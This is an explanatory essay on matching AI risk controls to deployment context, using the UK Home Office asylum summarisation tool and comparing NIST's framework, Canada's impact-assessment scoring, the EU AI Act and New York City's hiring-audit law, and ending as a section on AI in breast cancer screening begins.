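# Matching AI risk controls to the deployment setting when several options are reasonable

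## What risk controls are and what "context" means

An organisation that uses an AI system can usually protect people from its errors in several ways. It can have a person check the outputs, test the system beforehand, tell people about it and let them appeal, narrow what the system may do, restrict who may use it, or decide not to use it. Each of these is a risk control, a measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely, less severe or easier to put right. Governments, standards bodies and companies have published long lists of controls, but the lists are less helpful for choosing between several that look reasonable. This is because the choice depends on the deployment context, which means the setting, the purpose, the users, the affected people and the institutions around them.

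### One tool in three offices

A language model can be used to condense long documents into a page. A marketing office might use one to summarise customer comments. If the model drops a complaint or exaggerates a trend, the next campaign may be slightly worse, but staff can still read the original comments. The office can probably let staff use the tool as long as it keeps customers' personal details out and asks staff to look up any figure they rely on. Paying someone to check every summary would cost more than the errors do.

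On a hospital ward, the same model summarizes a patient's notes for the doctor coming on shift. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the patient could die before anyone opens the full record, so an appeals procedure would come too late. A better control is to have ordinary software, instead of the model, copy allergies, doses and current medicines directly from the record, and to have a clinician who knows the patient check the rest.

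The asylum office is a real case. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation. It turns interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, into short summaries for the officials deciding the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots of the tool in 2024. Technical specialists read every summary before an official saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Officials with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript, or 32% less time.

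A missing detail in this setting can make a truthful person look inconsistent, and the state may then send that person back to danger. The claimant is not there to object when the official reads the summary. Johari (2026), a legal commentator, argues that the tool reconstructs the claimant's account instead of retrieving it, and does not show the official where its version differs from the original. One could defend a specialist check of every summary, a link from each sentence to the transcript, a copy for the claimant to correct, or no tool at all here, though few people would defend any of these for the marketing office.

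### Risk and what remains of it

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Under the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is guidance for public bodies, a team scores each of the two from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

risk score = likelihood × impact

A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, 3 means 20% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 80%, and 5 means above 80%. Impact ranges from negligible to catastrophic.

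The method is quick but has weaknesses. A near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) and a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) both score 5, though hardly anyone would treat them alike. The likelihood score also depends on what the team counts. A 9% chance that one claimant's summary is faulty scores 2, but across thousands of claimants at least one faulty summary is practically certain, which scores 5. With an impact of 4, the same tool therefore scores either 8 or 20. The toolkit allows for weighting, and it has teams compare the scores with the organisation's "risk appetite", the level of risk its leaders are willing to accept. In the asylum case, those leaders would be deciding how much risk to accept when most of it falls on the claimants.

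Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. Suppose 90 of 1,000 summaries are faulty and reviewers catch two thirds of them, leaving 30. How much the risk has fallen depends on how serious the remaining faults are. If reviewers caught the misspelt names but missed the summaries that leave out accounts of torture, the residual risk is close to the original risk.

The toolkit lists four responses to a risk: avoid it, limit it, transfer it to a third party, or accept it. Transfer deserves some suspicion, because a contract that makes the supplier liable protects the department's budget without helping the claimant.

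Responsibility for controls usually falls on both the provider, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the case of the asylum tool, the deployer is the Home Office, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model through Microsoft's cloud service to produce the summaries. OpenAI can test how well its model summarises in general, but only the Home Office knows what its transcripts look like, how rushed its officials are and what happens to a claimant after a mistake.

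### Kinds of control, in the order in which they act

Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, reduce the field to 42 controls and map them onto about 50 AI risks. Their employer, Credo AI, sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in a tidy library. The mapping is still useful because it shows that one control can reduce several risks and several controls can reduce the same one. Each control also needs a "configuration", a set of concrete tasks for the particular use, but a precise method for choosing those tasks is outside the paper's scope. Grouping controls more coarsely, by when they act, is enough to show what each kind can catch.

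The first choice is whether to deploy the system at all. Not deploying it prevents every harm it would have caused, including those nobody foresaw. But whatever does the job instead will still have its own faults, such as a tired official missing things in a 50-page transcript.

A deployer that goes ahead can limit the system's purpose or its permissions. The Home Office's rule that officials may not decide a claim with the summary alone is a limit on purpose, and it works as long as officials follow it. A limit on permissions is technical, so software with read-only access to a database cannot alter a record, whatever anyone intends. Neither limit catches errors within the permitted use, such as a bad summary read by an authorised official for the intended purpose.

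Testing before use finds faults that are common in cases like those tested, but it can easily miss rare faults and faults that affect small groups. The Home Office logged 334 cases with the summary tool, and a fault that affects one case in 1,000 has about a 72% chance of not appearing in a sample that size. The evaluators found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but said the numbers were too small to check every other characteristic. They also found that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions. However, specialists in the pilot had already removed the bad summaries, so this result is little evidence of how the tool would perform without that check.

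Human review means that a person checks an output before anyone acts on it. A reviewer with enough time, knowledge and access to the original document can catch what looks wrong. Omissions are harder to catch, since a summary that leaves out an arrest reads just as smoothly as one that includes it. When the tool went live in April 2026, the minister responsible put forward human review as the safeguard. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) stated that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. But the 23 minutes saved came from getting through transcripts faster, and an official who reads every page as carefully as before would presumably save less. Some of the saving may be harmless, because officials described the summary as a refresher on a case they already knew, but the pilot does not show how much. Its evidence on over-reliance comes from 11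 interviews in which nobody felt that the summary had influenced them, and a person who had missed something because of the summary would be unlikely to know it.

Notice means telling people that a system is in use. It doesn't correct errors by itself, but people who don't know about the system have no reason to ask questions about it. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that the Home Office does not tell claimants when AI summarises their case. The group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, bases its account on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and replies to freedom of information requests.

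Monitoring after launch can reveal patterns that no single reviewer would see, such as a fault that recurs in one language or a slow decline in quality. But it comes too late to help the people whose cases revealed the pattern, and it depends on how thoroughly outputs are checked. Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of 56 that went to a second stage, 30 failed. Open Rights Group acknowledges that the criteria for failing are unclear, so the 22% and the pilot's 9% may not measure the same thing. A clearer problem is that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases that officials processed in those months. If the first-stage rate held throughout, about 15,000 summaries had faults,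 of which the specialists found about 45.

Appeal and redress come last. They draw on knowledge that nobody inside the institution has, because the claimant knows what happened to them and what they said about it. They are the core of contestability, a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. They fail people who never hear of the error, lack the money or strength to fight, or suffer harm that no later ruling can reverse. In the asylum case, Open Rights Group points out that applicants cannot see or correct the AI summary of their interview. Appealing against a refusal is a poor substitute for correcting the summary when the error is in the summary and the claimant has never read it.

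### Removing a hazard instead of watching for it

Safety engineers have a rule of thumb for ordering controls, called the hierarchy of controls. The first choice is to remove the hazard. If that is impossible, the next choice is to replace it with something less dangerous, and then to put a physical barrier around it. Warnings, training and procedures come after that, followed by protective equipment for the individual. Controls near the top work even if nobody is paying attention, whereas those near the bottom depend on people doing the right thing every time. For example, a guard over a saw blade protects a tired worker who has forgotten the warning sign.

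The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) similarly advises starting work on an AI system's safety as early as possible in planning and design, since this can prevent the conditions that make the system dangerous. The ward example works this way, because a model that never writes the allergy list cannot get it wrong. The asylum tool could partly do the same. If it only quoted passages, with page numbers, it could not distort a claimant's words, though it could still pick the wrong passages. Page references alone would make checking much easier. The pilot version had none, because its designers wanted to keep the technology simple, and some officials told the Home Office that the lack of references meant they saved little time.

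The hierarchy is only a rule of thumb. Removing a hazard often means giving up a benefit, and someone has to estimate its size. For the asylum tool, that estimate is shaky because the pilot was too small to establish value for money. Open Rights Group analysed later figures and found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. Staffing or the mix of cases may have changed, so this does not show that the tool slowed decisions down. But the efficiency argument still rests on a small pilot, which makes the option of not deploying harder to dismiss.

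### Questions that make up a context

Context is more useful for choosing a risk control when a deployer knows what to look at. Six questions cover most of the relevant context, and a deployer can answer them before choosing a control. They concern the affected population, meaning the people who experience the effects of the system's outputs or actions, whether or not they use it.

| Question | Marketing office | Hospital ward | Asylum office |
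|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is an error, and can anyone undo it? | Minor; staff redo the work | Possibly fatal within hours | Return to danger; a correction may come too late |
| How many people does it reach? | A few colleagues | Each patient on the ward | About 70,000 cases in four months |
| Can they see it and contest it? | Yes, they hold the originals | Some can, if awake and asked | No, claimants do not see the summary |
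| Are some more vulnerable? | Rarely | Unconscious or confused patients | Survivors of torture, people who need an interpreter |
| Did they choose to be exposed? | Largely | Seldom | No |
| Can the institution run the control it promises? | There is little to run | Depends on staffing at night | Doubtful on the evidence so far |

The stakes of a decision, meaning how severe and how reversible its harms are, mostly determine when a control has to act. If an error is easy to undo, a deployer can wait for a complaint and then fix it, which is often least burdensome for everyone. The control has to act before the harm when nobody can undo it, with appeal as a fallback. NIST likewise reserves the most urgent priority and the most thorough process for risks of serious injury or death.

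Using a model on more people increases the total harm an error can do, and it can also make a pattern of errors harder to notice. A model's recurring error appears in every office that uses the model, whereas an official's affects only that official's cases. Reviewers who each see a few cases may all mistake the model's error for a one-off. Wide use therefore strengthens the argument for monitoring across cases, even where a person already reviews each one.

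Visibility determines who can find an error. Marketing staff will notice a bad summary because they know the customers. When the only person who could spot the mistake never sees the output, the deployer has to show it to them or add other checks to try to make up for their absence. Vulnerability changes what counts as a good test result, since an acceptable average can hide a high error rate among people who speak through an interpreter. Choice affects how much risk the deployer may fairly impose, because someone whose application goes through a tool can't drop it the way someone who picked it can.

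Deployers may be most tempted to skip the last question, about the institution's own capacity. In his April answer, Norris said experts were still testing a companion tool that searches country policy information. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had ceased. A control that lapses leaves the risk where it was before, and may leave it higher if officials become less careful because they believe someone else is checking.

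### How the NIST framework handles context

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, is the best-known attempt to build context into a general method. Its four functions are "govern", which covers responsibilities and culture; "map", which covers the setting and possible harms; "measure", which covers testing; and "manage", which covers the response. Organisations may choose among the actions listed under each function, which NIST does not present as a checklist.

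The framework accounts for context through profiles. According to NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a use-case profile applies the functions to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing, given its requirements, its resources and the risk it can tolerate. A current profile records how an organisation manages AI risk now, and a target profile records the outcomes it needs. The organisation then plans how to close the gaps between them. For the asylum tool, a current profile would record a sample of 0.3% and no notice to claimants. A target profile might require page references in every summary and a copy for the claimant. Cross-sectoral profiles cover risks that recur in many settings, such as those of large language models.

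NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI, from July 2024, and a plan for another profile. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the concept for the planned profile in April. It is for operators of critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. Sector regulators do similar tailoring. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has a framework that gives examiners headings for permitted use, human checks, testing and monitoring, with illustrative risk tiers (OCC, 2026).

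NIST is revising the framework. According to the current online version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No revised version had appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still stands. Its vocabulary may also change, because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the framework under its old name.

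A deployer can use a profile to record its answers about context, but the deployer still has to choose the control. NIST says that analysis can expose a trade-off, that resolving it depends on the values that matter in the setting, and that the organisation should be able to justify the result openly. Because the framework is voluntary, a deployer can write a good target profile and never meet it, which is one reason legislators have attached binding duties to particular uses.

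## Public rules that assign controls by context

Legislators writing binding rules for AI have to decide which deployments get which controls before seeing those deployments. Canada's federal government uses a points system. Each department fills in a questionnaire about its AI system, and a higher score brings more duties. The European Union lists uses, and a system meant for a listed use carries the duties attached to that use. New York City defines an automated hiring tool, and employers decide for themselves whether their software meets the definition.

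All of these rules depend on the organisation that builds or uses a system to describe it honestly, but they differ a good deal in how much of that description anyone else can see.

### Canada: a points score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients, or related assessments. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered even if it supports only one step and an officer makes the final decision.

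Before such a system goes live, the department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a structured record of whom the system may harm and how. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that in the May 2026 version, the department starts with 65 questions about risk. Each answer earns points according to how much risk it adds.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
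|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating; effects on people with disabilities |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities; who built it and who answers for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs; whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health and income; how long effects last and whether anyone can reverse them |
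| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information; security classification; steps against bias |

The sum is the raw impact score, out of 169. The department then answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. Four of them concern consultation. The other 37 concern data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its raw score, and one that earns less takes off nothing:

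current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation score is at least 80% of 77

current score = raw score, otherwise

The impact level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, the system stays at Level III. A 62nd point takes the department past the 80% mark, which lowers the current score to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and moves the system down to Level II.

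The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match what it built. It publishes the second set of results and must review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The level then determines the duties, which Appendix C of the directive lists. The main ones are these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
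|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One qualified expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | As Level II | Two qualified experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The same, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | A general explanation of common results, published | An explanation to the client with any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
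| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | People intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The table follows the directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, so a department should check the current wording. Under the tool's instructions, peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

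In the example above, a single mitigation point would remove the duty to have a person make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the mitigation is good, but the mitigation score covers things like consultation and privacy, and a department could earn most of the points without doing anything that catches a wrong decision.

### One federal assessment, from answers to duties

Canada's Employment Insurance programme, which pays people who have lost their jobs, uses a machine-learning model to manage part of its workload. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the model describes a system that sorts and triages large sets of data. The programme has changed its workload process to put active claims first. If a client asks about a file, officers go ahead with the recalculation, and a separate branch reviews contentious issues that clients did not declare.

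The answers gave a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department used an earlier version of the tool, but on today's scale the steps would be as follows:

1. The mitigation score is 29 out of 77, or 38%. This is far below 80%, so the department takes nothing off.
2. The current score therefore stays at 30.
3. 30 out of 169 is 18%, which is Level I.

The published result was also a current score of 30 and Level 1. The department therefore did not have to arrange a peer review or give notice, and the system could operate without a person taking part in each decision. The department still had to publish a general explanation of common results and meet the duties that apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring outcomes and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

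Level I may well be right for a model that mostly affects the order in which officers do their work. But recalculating a file when the client asks is a weak safeguard at Level I, because nobody has to tell clients that a model is involved. The low mitigation score also made no difference, because the score has no effect at Level I.

### What points can hide

Adding points lets a low score in one area make up for a high score in another. The decision and impact areas are worth at most 60 points combined. A system with the worst possible answers in both, and no points anywhere else, would reach 36% and count as having "moderate" impact. It could then refuse people without human involvement. A real system of that kind would almost certainly use personal data and score points for it, but it would need about 25 more to reach Level III. The data questions are worth 55 points, more than all 20 questions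 about the system's effects on people.

The score also depends on what the department knows. Under the instructions, a team that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. A team that has never checked whether its system works worse for some group of clients may get the same score as a team that checked and found no problem.

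The best reply is that the results are public. A journalist or a claimants' group can dispute published answers more easily than an official's unwritten judgement that a system is low-risk. A score also lets a department work out its likely duties during design, when changes are easier to make. The government can also fix flaws in the questionnaire. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes an earlier version with 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, compared with 65 and 41 now. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress and has also revised the scoring. Because of these changes, scores from different years may not be comparable.

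Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony on openparliament.ca that people applying it wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one. Publication does less to solve this problem. The level determines whether a department needs a peer review, but not how accurate the system has to be or what the reviewers should do if it falls short.

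### The European Union: a list of uses

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts systems into four tiers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the top tier now has nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping
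- emotion recognition at work and in education
- sorting people by biometrics to infer certain protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material

Several of these have exceptions or conditions in the legal text.

High-risk systems are legal, but the provider and the deployer must meet many duties. The next category down is systems with transparency duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots must now tell users that they are talking to an AI, and that AI-generated images, video and audio must carry labels and machine-readable marks. The law classes all other systems as minimal or no risk. The system that the marketing office uses to summarise customer comments would normally fall into this last category.

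A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is under product safety law, if the system is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Software that sorts CVs is on the list because of its purpose, regardless of the model it runs on.

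Article 6(3) has an exemption for systems with a listed use that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It can apply if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
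- does preparatory work for an assessment on the list

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning those that automatically evaluate aspects of a person such as work performance or behaviour. A program that ranks job applicants would therefore stay in the high-risk tier, though one that sorts applications into folders by file type could probably leave it.

The provider makes this judgement. It must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and enter the system in an EU database. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps both duties but reduces the information the database requires. National authorities can ask for the provider's assessment.

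### What high-risk status requires

For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information and training they need. This order resembles the safety engineers' hierarchy, which puts redesign first and instructions last. The residual risk must be "acceptable", but lawyers disagree about how much risk reduction that requires.

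Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, reject or override an output, and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This control differs from Canada's, although both are forms of human involvement. At Level III, Canada requires a person to make each final decision. The EU requires that a person be able to intervene, which could mean checking every case or watching a dashboard. Under Article 14, the choice depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put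 people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere (EDPS, 2026). The EU approach gives deployers more freedom to fit the control to the setting, but also to choose a weak one.

### Why the dates moved

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The original Act had them start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for products. The amended Act moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (White &amp; Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

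The amending regulation gives two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems. A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. Without the standards, it has to work out for itself what counts as, say, adequate oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

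The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the readiness of these supports. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they apply even if the standards are not ready.

Sources disagree about when legislators adopted the amendment. The Parliament's briefing gives 29 May 2026. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body, reports that the Parliament and the ministers formally adopted it in June, and Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, also places the Parliament's vote in June. The votes probably took place in June, because the negotiators reached their compromise only in May. The regulation was signed on 8 July, the date in its title, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July.

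The delay leaves affected people with less protection in the meantime. An employer in the EU can use a CV-ranking system until December 2027 without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. Other critics think the delay did too little for businesses. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to gain time.

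### How a list ages

None of the eight banned practices in the Act's 2024 text dealt specifically with "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes. Within two years, the amendment added a ban on them, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible output and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them. The episode supports both sides of the argument about lists, because legislators did update this one, but only after use of the apps had become widespread.

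The high-risk list in Annex III is easier to extend. The Commission can add a use without a new law if the use falls within an area already on the list and poses at least as much risk as the existing entries. Adding a harmful use in a new area requires legislation.

A list is also easy to check. A job applicant or a small company can look up whether recruitment software is on it, without scoring 65 answers or knowing how much weight a manager gives to a ranking. Borderline cases are harder to judge. The EU's legislators concluded that the original definition of a "safety component" was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and risked covering too many. Their amendment limits the term to systems with a safety function, which depends on the intended purpose "as determined by the provider". Software that only improves convenience or performance is generally excluded.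 The amendment makes the definition clearer, but it also gives more weight to how providers describe their own products.

### New York City: a definition that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a notice that includes a right to "opt out" by requesting another process or an accommodation. But the employer does not have to offer a human alternative unless another law requires it, so many applicants can opt out only by not applying.

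The audit measures how often a tool favours each group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the highest rate:

impact ratio = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though the result might be useful to someone suing under discrimination law.

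Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how it uses the software. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment. Two employers can therefore use the same model on similar applicants and have different duties. An employer that counts the model's ranking as 40% of a decision, with an interview at 30% and a work sample at 30%, is covered. If it lowers the ranking's weight to 30% and raises the interview's to 40%, it is not covered. The applicants can't see the weights, and a busy recruiter may follow the ranking anyway.

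### What researchers found in New York

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked a few months after it took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 trained Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted a bias audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

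The study found no audit for 373 of the 391 employers (95%), but it cannot show that they were breaking the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider could not tell which from the missing audit. The study's term for this is "null compliance". The 95% figure is the best available measure of how often the law leaves an employer's status unclear to the people it is meant to protect.

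Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, and 26 replies are too few to represent the whole sample. But other cases suggest that some employers misunderstood the law or were trying to avoid it. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is not enough to put a tool outside the law's definition.

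The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent low-wage work. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. A larger search found similarly few audits. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although over 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may be outside the law's definition, so the gap does not measure violations either.

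The published audits probably overrepresent good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the first study were below 0.8, the four-fifths mark. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that in their experience many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that mark, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a bad result would be rational for an employer, because the law's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost more.

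Missing data can also make a result look better than it is. In the example with a ratio of exactly 0.8, suppose ten more women applied without stating their sex, and three of them advanced. The true rate for women would be 43 out of 110, or 0.39, and the ratio would be 0.78. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants with missing demographic data, they found that tools could often violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were very small, which the rules permit. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups, so the audits were least useful to some of the people with the strongest reasons to want one.

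### What the state's auditors found

In New York, an employer that wrongly decided it was not covered had little reason to worry about the regulator. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and an applicant who does not know that a tool ranked them would not know to complain. When the first study came out, its researchers knew of no complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. City staff had not used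 their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The definition may explain some of the low number of published audits, but employers also had little reason to apply it carefully when nobody was likely to check. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. It is unclear whether much of that enforcement will involve hiring tools.

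### When an organisation decides that a rule does not cover it

The argument for self-classification is that regulators have almost no alternative. Employers use software to schedule interviews, summarise CVs and match candidates to openings, and a city department could not inspect every program before use. In most areas of law, companies work out for themselves which rules apply to them. A broader definition might also make an employer pay for an annual audit of a program that only books meeting rooms.

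The New York evidence is a stronger argument against letting employers decide that the law doesn't cover them without having to write down their reasons, register the tool or tell anyone. Under the EU's exemption, the provider also makes the initial judgement itself, but it has to document that judgement and enter the system in a database, which gives authorities a starting point for checking it. The high-risk rules are still a year away, so we don't yet know how well this will work. A provider could write a weak justification and rely on no one asking for it. Canada's rules cover systems that only assist an official, which removes the easiest way to avoid them, but departments still score their own questionnaires.

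A central register would make audits easier to find. New York has none, and some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the old one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository, preserved copies and a standard format. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, a city could also require any employer that uses hiring software but considers it outside the law to publish a short statement explaining why. The statement would cost far less than an audit, and an applicant could challenge it.

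The choice of rule can matter a lot for a single tool, such as the UK Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews, which none of these laws governs. The Home Office could argue that the tool needs no audit or notice under a definition like New York's, because a summary is not a score or a ranking and officials give more weight to the full evidence. Asylum is a high-risk area on the EU's list, but the supplier could argue that summarising an interview is preparatory work. The counter-argument is that a summary can influence the result if it leaves out an arrest. An authority could at least ask to see the supplier's reasoning.

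Canada's directive would cover the tool because it helps officials decide. At Level III, the department would have to let a person make the final decision. Home Office officials already do this, so the duty would add no protection. The notice and explanation duties would add some, because claimants would learn that a model had summarised their interview and, if they were refused, what part it had played in the decision.

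## Breast cancer screening and the second human reader

Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act both rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. Breast cancer screening offers some of the best evidence on how well people do this, because researchers can follow women for years after a scan and count the cancers that screening missed.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one. A further review determines whether to recall the woman for more tests if the radiologists disagree or, in some centres, if either suspects cancer. Most of this work goes into normal scans. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one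 for every 2,300 extra readings. The UK also has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, a shortfall forecast to reach 40% by 2028, according to Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

Recalling a healthy woman (a false positive) causes worry and sometimes a needless biopsy. A missed cancer can do more damage. It may turn up as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between a clear screen and the next one. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. In about 20% to 30% of interval cancers, researchers who reviewed the earlier mammogram found highly suspicious signs.

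### Four ways to divide the reading

A programme could keep two radiologists on every scan. It already knows how its readers perform, and it doesn't have to trust new software. But two radiologists still miss visible cancers, and a programme that can't find enough radiologists may have to make women wait.

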